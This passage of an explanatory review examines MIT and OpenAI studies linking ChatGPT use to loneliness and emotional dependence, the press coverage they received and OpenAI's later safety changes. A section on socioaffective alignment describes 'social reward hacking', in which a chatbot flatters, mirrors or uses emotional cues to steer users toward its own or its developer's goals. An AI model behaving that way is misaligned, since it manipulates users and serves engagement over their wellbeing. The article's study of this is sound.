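The authors caution against treating the four patterns as four kinds of people. They linked each element to an outcome separately, and the elements need not occur together in the same person. If four unrelated traits each occur in 30% of people, fewer than 1% of people have all four. The patterns are therefore closer to four lists of risk factors than to the seven profiles of companion-chatbot users described earlier, which came from sorting actual people.

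The technology-dependent pattern is still a useful reminder that dependence doesn't require intimacy. Someone who checks every work decision with ChatGPT might be upset to lose it without ever thinking of it as a friend. The link with trust also appears in the October version. The link with practical conversations is weaker because it relies on a difference between assigned topics.

### How well the evidence supports the proposals

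The trial gives little support to the idea that chatbots should become more distant as use grows. No participant used a chatbot that did this. The closest thing to a distant chatbot was the neutral voice, and in the March analysis its heavy users did worse than heavy users of text on two of the four outcomes, which is, if anything, evidence against emotional distance.

Another March result supports the same point. Phang and colleagues report that people who scored high on dependence and problematic use after the first week improved more with the engaging voice than with text. The warmer voice may have helped the people a cautious designer would most want a chatbot to keep at a distance. But this result covers only a subgroup, and the analysis's main findings about voice no longer held after the October revision, so it would also be a poor basis for making chatbots warmer.

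Encouraging people to see their friends seems more promising, although the trial did not test that separately either. Text ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human connection more often than either voice did, with no detectable benefit in the October version. The conditions differed in many other ways, so the reminders could still have had a small effect. In Guingrich and Graziano's later experiment, people who used a companion chatbot reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks than people who played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, but a suggestion to phone someone might work better when the person already wants company.

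The proposal about vulnerable users has firmer support, because the links between personal traits and emotional dependence don't rely on differences between the assigned conditions. But these users are hard to identify. ChatGPT did not collect much of the information the researchers gathered by questionnaire, and looking for signs of vulnerability in conversations means analyzing some of the most private things people write. The researchers also did not specifically study vulnerable people, and they excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

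Testing for psychosocial outcomes is probably the best of the proposals, and the October revision strengthens the case for it. A developer who graded only the chatbot's replies would have seen a large gap in empathy between the text and neutral-voice versions, and could have wrongly assumed that users felt the difference a month later.

The link between trust and dependence makes it plausible that teaching people to see chatbots more realistically would help. But nobody in the trial received such education, and trust may be as much a result of attachment as a cause of it. Lee's earlier experiment with fake predictions also gives some reason for doubt, since participants who were more familiar with AI were not detectably less convinced by the AI prediction. A course on emotional effects would teach people more than familiarity does, but knowing about an effect doesn't necessarily protect them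 from it.

### Whether to act on the associations

Developers could reasonably act before anyone has established whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness. Even if the two are linked only because lonely people chat more, heavy use would still be a sign of loneliness, so a reminder to see a friend would reach people who are somewhat more likely to need it. A reminder is also easy to add, and at worst it would annoy a contented user.

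A chatbot that becomes colder is riskier. If a widower talks to ChatGPT for two hours every evening and its replies become shorter and more formal because he has used it so much, he loses some comfort without gaining a friend. He may take the change as a rejection, and some people in the platform survey expected a change in the chatbot's personality to upset them. He could also switch to a less scrupulous company's chatbot. *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, a March 2025 column in the newsletter Platformer, notes that Nomi and Replika advertised passionate relationships and "AI soulmates", and sold extras to deepen them.

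Time spent is also only a rough guide to who needs help, because its link with loneliness in the trial was small. A rule that made the chatbot colder after an hour would mostly affect people who were not noticeably lonelier than others, including people practicing French or fixing a spreadsheet.

A developer could settle much of this by randomly assigning consenting heavy users to an unchanged chatbot, one with reminders, or one that gradually becomes more distant, then measuring their loneliness and socialization several months later. Phang and colleagues think ChatGPT users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. Requiring consent would make the sample less typical, but it seems right, particularly if one of the chatbots might make people feel abandoned.

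### Socioaffective alignment and social reward hacking

Phang and colleagues treat these design questions as part of socioaffective alignment, an idea they take from Kirk and colleagues (2025). An AI system is aligned in this sense if it completes its tasks and also fits well into a person's emotional and social life. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still fail by this standard if, over a year, its user stopped seeing friends.

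One way a chatbot can fail is through social reward hacking, the flattery and mirroring mentioned at the start. Phang and colleagues also use the term for a model that uses emotional cues to change what a user does or wants, to serve its own goals or its developer's. A model can do this without intending to manipulate anyone, since it can learn to flatter because users rate flattery highly.

The authors admit that this is hard to tell apart from ordinary support. In their example, a chatbot encourages a discouraged language learner to keep going. The chatbot is trying to influence what the learner wants, but towards a goal the learner chose.

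If the learner would do better in an evening class, "Don't give up, let's do ten more minutes" could serve the company's interest in keeping a user more than the user's interest in speaking Spanish. The sentence would be the same either way, so to judge it, someone would have to know how the learner's Spanish was progressing after several months and whether the chatbot ever suggested the class.

Phang and colleagues therefore want researchers to study long periods of use, not just single conversations. They leave open whether any measurement of a conversation can predict its long-term effects, and whether some people are more susceptible to social reward hacking than others. Neither of their studies shows that ChatGPT engaged in social reward hacking, because the authors could not tell whether the model was steering heavy users towards emotional conversations or responding to what those users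 already wanted.

### Press coverage and the authors' replies

Many news outlets covered the papers in March 2025, and some headlines were much stronger than the findings. MIT Media Lab's list of coverage includes Gizmodo's "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots" and a Vice headline about heavy users becoming "emotionally addicted". But on average, participants ended the trial very slightly less lonely, and their emotional dependence after a week was near the bottom of the scale. Engadget and New Atlas were more careful and wrote that ChatGPT use was linked to loneliness. Fortune's *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025) fell in between, suggesting a cause but hedging it.

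The articles themselves were often better. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* noted that emotional conversations were common only among a small group of heavy users. Platformer warned that the studies did not show ChatGPT causing loneliness, but then said they suggested that lonely people seek out chatbots, which is another causal claim the studies can't establish. It also described the platform data as conversations from 4,076 people who had agreed to take part, but 4,076 is the number of survey responses, and the conversations came from a much larger analysis.

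The authors who spoke to reporters were mostly cautious. Phang told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study" and that other researchers would need to replicate them. In a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, Fang warned against concluding that more chatbot use is necessarily harmful, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot and time spent was not one of its main experimental factors. The joint statement by the two institutions, MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, also advises against generalizing from the results.

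Pat Pataranutaporn, another MIT co-author, told Platformer the takeaway was that the effects depend on a chatbot's design and on how people interact with it. After the October revision, his claim about design looks doubtful as a summary of the trial. A very different design, such as a romantic companion app, could still matter.

Lee does not appear to have given a public talk or interview about the studies. MIT News and MIT Media Lab point to broadcast interviews with Fang. Maes and Pataranutaporn discussed companion chatbots on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology (2025). Pataranutaporn still argues for judging AI by whether it improves people's lives rather than by short-term engagement, most recently in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* (2026).

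The October revision seems to have attracted far less attention. Engadget and Platformer had both reported that voice mode reduced the harms, and the joint statement still gave the March findings on voice and conversation type in August 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries come closer to the revised result in their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They write that voice mode "didn't make a difference" and that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, but they don't mention that the researchers had earlier reported a different result.

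### What OpenAI changed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also give the clearest evidence that the research influenced ChatGPT. OpenAI's interest began with Advanced Voice Mode in 2024, when outside testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The safety researchers said one idea from the resulting study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees said some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

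The complaint about size is only partly fair. The trial was large enough to compare text and voice reasonably well, and a larger one of the same design would still not have randomized how much time people spent with the chatbot. That limitation justified testing break reminders before relying on them, but not shelving a feature so easy to add.

By October 2025, ChatGPT had break reminders. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would also test future models for "emotional reliance" as a standard part of its safety checks. It defines this as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which combines parts of what the trial called emotional dependence and problematic use. OpenAI also made its written rules for the model more explicit about respecting users' relationships with other people.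 The announcement refers to "prior work" on emotional reliance but does not name the MIT studies in its text, so it is weaker evidence of their influence than the history of the break reminders.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 600,000 of the 400 million weekly users ChatGPT had in February 2025. The estimate is uncertain, because a detector for something so rare can easily produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 50 out of 100,000 users have a problem. A detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 150 people, of whom about 100 are fine. These false alarms matter little if the chatbot responds with a kind word about friends, but much more if it responds by withdrawing.

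OpenAI wrote a sample reply to a user who says they prefer talking to AI. The chatbot thanks the user, says it wants to add to what other people give them rather than replace it, and tells them they deserve connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The reply is kind, and a cold one could hurt a lonely person, but ending on a question also invites the user to keep chatting.

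The company reported that the updated model broke its rules on emotional reliance about 80% less often in recent use. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model in the trial. The clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of judgments across the mental health categories, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab also found that the new model did much better in simulated mental health crises but still struggled when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

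OpenAI has since moved to longer tests, in which a simulated user keeps talking and adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 update, gives results for emotional reliance: 96.1% of the main model's messages followed the rules, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two comparable and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. The company has stricter rules for teenagers. The chatbot should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also encourages them to take breaks.

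Long simulated conversations are a step towards what Phang and colleagues asked for, since some problems may appear only after many exchanges. But these tests assess only what the chatbot writes. A simulated user can't become lonelier or stop calling family, so OpenAI's scores don't show whether the changes have improved anyone's well-being.
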